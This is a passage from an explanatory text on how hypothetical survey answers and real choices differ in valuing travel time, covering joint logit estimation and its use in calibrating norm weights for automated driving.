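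Shoppers usually overstate what they would pay, whereas drivers mostly understate what time is worth to them. One reason may be that drivers underestimate how unpleasant traffic is until they are sitting in it. Similarly, in an experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe, people paid more to avoid eating something nasty when the choice was real than when it was imaginary.

Many studies find that surveys are inaccurate about how often people will buy something but accurate about how they trade one feature against another. In one, people overstated how likely they were to buy a steak, but not how much more they would pay for one kind than for another. If this held for norms, answers to posed questions would give the right weights and mislead only about people's general readiness to act. The State Route 91 case is less hopeful, because the value of time is itself a trade-off between two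 features, time and money.

The gap isn't inevitable, even in transport. *Updating the Value of Travel Time* (Dekker, Batley and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government, describes a Sydney study that combined satellite tracking of real trips with hypothetical choices. The value of time spent in a car was only somewhat higher when estimated from real trips than from hypothetical choices, and the margins of error largely overlapped.

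### Estimating from both kinds of choice at once

Joint estimation fits a single model to the posed and the real choices. It uses the logistic formula that Helou and colleagues applied to their crowd's judgments, L(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), once for each kind of choice:

real: P(express) = L(a + w · x)

posed: P(express) = L(μ(a + b + (w + d) · x))

Here x lists the differences between the lanes in toll, time and reliability, w lists the weights, and a is a general leaning toward the express lanes. The posed equation has the same preferences plus three additions. The noise scale μ is below 1 if posed answers are more erratic than real choices and above 1 if they are steadier. The correction b allows for a different general leaning, and d holds a correction for each weight. The procedure is then:

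1. Decide which weights the two kinds of choice share, and set their corrections in d to zero.
2. Guess all the other numbers, and compute the probability of every real choice and every posed answer.
3. Adjust the numbers until the whole set of choices and answers is as probable as possible.
4. Predict behavior with the real equation alone, leaving out μ, b and d.

The first step matters most. If every weight has its own correction, the answers to posed questions can't help estimate the real weights, but if no weight has one, any bias in those answers carries over into the estimates.

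Suppose that on every real trip the express lanes are more reliable by the same amount, so the record reveals nothing about the weight of reliability, just as a record without conflicts leaves norm weights open. The posed questions do vary reliability. Fitting each kind of choice separately gives the first two rows of this table, with invented numbers:

| | Toll, per dollar | Time saved, per minute | Delay avoided, per minute |
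|---|---|---|---|
| Real choices | −1 | 0.4 | Unknown |
| Posed answers | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Posed answers, rescaled to match on toll (μ = 0.5) | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Posed answers, rescaled to match on time (μ = 0.25) | −2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Drivers value a minute saved at $0.40, or $24 an hour, in their real choices, and at half that in their answers to posed questions. If the toll weight is the same for both kinds of choice, the noise scale is 0.5, the correction for time is −0.2, and avoiding a minute of delay is worth $0.30. If the time weight is the same instead, the noise scale is 0.25, the correction for the toll is −1, and avoiding a minute of delay is worth $0.60.

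Both versions fit the data perfectly, and more answers to the same questions wouldn't help to choose between them. The choice depends on what caused the bias. The toll weight is the one to share if drivers misjudge only ordinary travel time, and the time weight is the one to share if they reject hypothetical tolls in protest.

Small and colleagues cautiously let the average weights on toll, time and reliability differ between real and posed choices. They assumed the two kinds of choice had mainly two things in common, which were how much these weights vary from person to person and the effects of traits such as age and sex. The real choices alone were too few and too similar to reveal that variation. The estimated noise scale was 1.34, which suggests that the posed answers were, if anything, less noisy than the real choices, although the estimate is imprecise.

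Dekker and colleagues recommend sharing more. They suggest using real trips to set the overall value of time, and posed choices to supply multipliers for things that real trips rarely isolate, such as reliability. This amounts to matching on time, as in the last row of the table.

### What this would require for norms

The same method could greatly reduce the number of real conflicts that a learner needs. Take ten norms, one of which is to avoid delay, and measure the other nine weights in seconds of delay. Posed questions can estimate all nine. If people take an imaginary delay too lightly, as the drivers in California seem to, all nine will be too high by the same proportion, and a single factor κ will correct them:

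real weight = κ × posed weight

Suppose that, in their answers, people treat a second over the solid line as being as bad as 10 seconds of delay, and a second too close to a cyclist as being as bad as 50. In a log of real blocked lanes, however, they cross the line as though a second over it were only as bad as 5 seconds of delay. Then κ is 5/10, or 0.5, and the weight for the cyclist falls from 50 to 25, even if the log contains no cyclists. One common kind of conflict has corrected every weight, without waiting for all 45 pairs of norms to conflict.

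The log has to contain some real conflicts, including stops of different lengths, because if every driver waits, we can only put a lower limit on κ. It also has to record what the drivers knew. Commuters on State Route 91 could read the toll on a sign and knew from experience how long each lane took, but a driver behind a delivery truck can only guess when it will leave.

The people in the log should also be the same people who answer the questions, or at least comparable to them. Brownstone and Small found that drivers' value of time was higher on the San Diego road than on State Route 91, but about the same after adjusting for income and commute length. Without such an adjustment, a learner could mistake a difference between two groups for a difference between what people say and what they do.

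The correction also favors what people do over what they say. Brownstone and Small lean toward the values from real behavior too, partly because planners weighing a road project's costs and benefits need to know how people respond to actual travel times. That reason doesn't apply to norms that people often break out of habit, such as keeping a safe distance.

### When the bias differs from norm to norm

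A single factor works only if the bias is the same for all nine weights. Suppose people judge delay correctly in a survey but exaggerate their respect for the solid line because crossing it is illegal. The log of blocked lanes would look the same, and κ would again come out at 0.5. But the answers about the cyclist would be accurate, so that weight should stay at 50.

The mistake could be dangerous. If a car can avoid a 70-second wait by driving too close to a cyclist for two seconds, a weight of 25 gives a penalty of 50, which is less than 70, so the car squeezes past. With the correct weight of 50, the penalty is 100 and the car waits.

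The bias is likely to differ between norms. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people overstated what they would pay toward a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher. The experimenters suggest that people enjoy seeing themselves as good, and in a survey they can do so without paying. Norms differ in the same way, since sparing a cyclist flatters a person's self-image much more than keeping up with traffic does.

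A learner can test for uneven bias if its log contains a second kind of conflict. Drivers often have to choose between staying behind a bicycle and passing it too closely, and these choices would give a separate estimate of κ. If the two estimates agreed, a common correction would be more credible. If they didn't, each kind of norm would need its own correction, and there would be none for a norm that never came into conflict in the log. Posed answers would then be least trustworthy for the rarest conflicts, where a learner needs them most.

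### Questions built around a real trip

Reducing the bias in the survey itself would be better. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues cover 56 tests of ten ways to do this. The most popular is to warn people that survey answers tend to be biased and ask them to choose as they would in real life. This often helps but seldom removes the whole gap. Asking people to swear to answer honestly did not change the stated values in three of four studies.

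Many of these methods aim to stop people from exaggerating what they would pay. About half of the tests of them had no realistic choices to compare with and mostly checked whether the stated values went down. Drivers already understate the value of their time, so a method that lowers stated values would make their answers less accurate.

A more promising approach for driving starts from a real trip the person has made. Survey researchers make the chosen option worse, or the rejected one better, and ask whether the person would switch. In a study of commuters that Haghani and colleagues describe, ordinary hypothetical questions gave too low a value of time, while these questions gave a value statistically indistinguishable from the real one. *An empirical investigation of values of travel time savings* (2020) also found a significantly smaller gap between stated and real values when the questions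 started from a real trip and showed the full range of possible travel times. But a laboratory experiment found that referring to a real situation lowered the stated value of time, which could widen the gap.

For norms, this would mean basing several hypothetical conflicts on each real one. If a log shows that a driver waited 15 seconds behind a truck, the car could ask that evening whether they would have waited a minute, or whether they would have crossed the line if the cyclist had been farther away. The driver would still remember the street, the traffic and how late they were.

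The answers would need careful handling, because the questions depend on what the driver did. Someone who waited may have had a reason missing from the log, such as a sleeping child, and that reason will affect every answer about the same stop. A learner that treated the answers as independent evidence would overestimate how much the driver cares about the solid line. Statistical methods exist for this problem, but they work better when the same driver has also answered questions about other stops.
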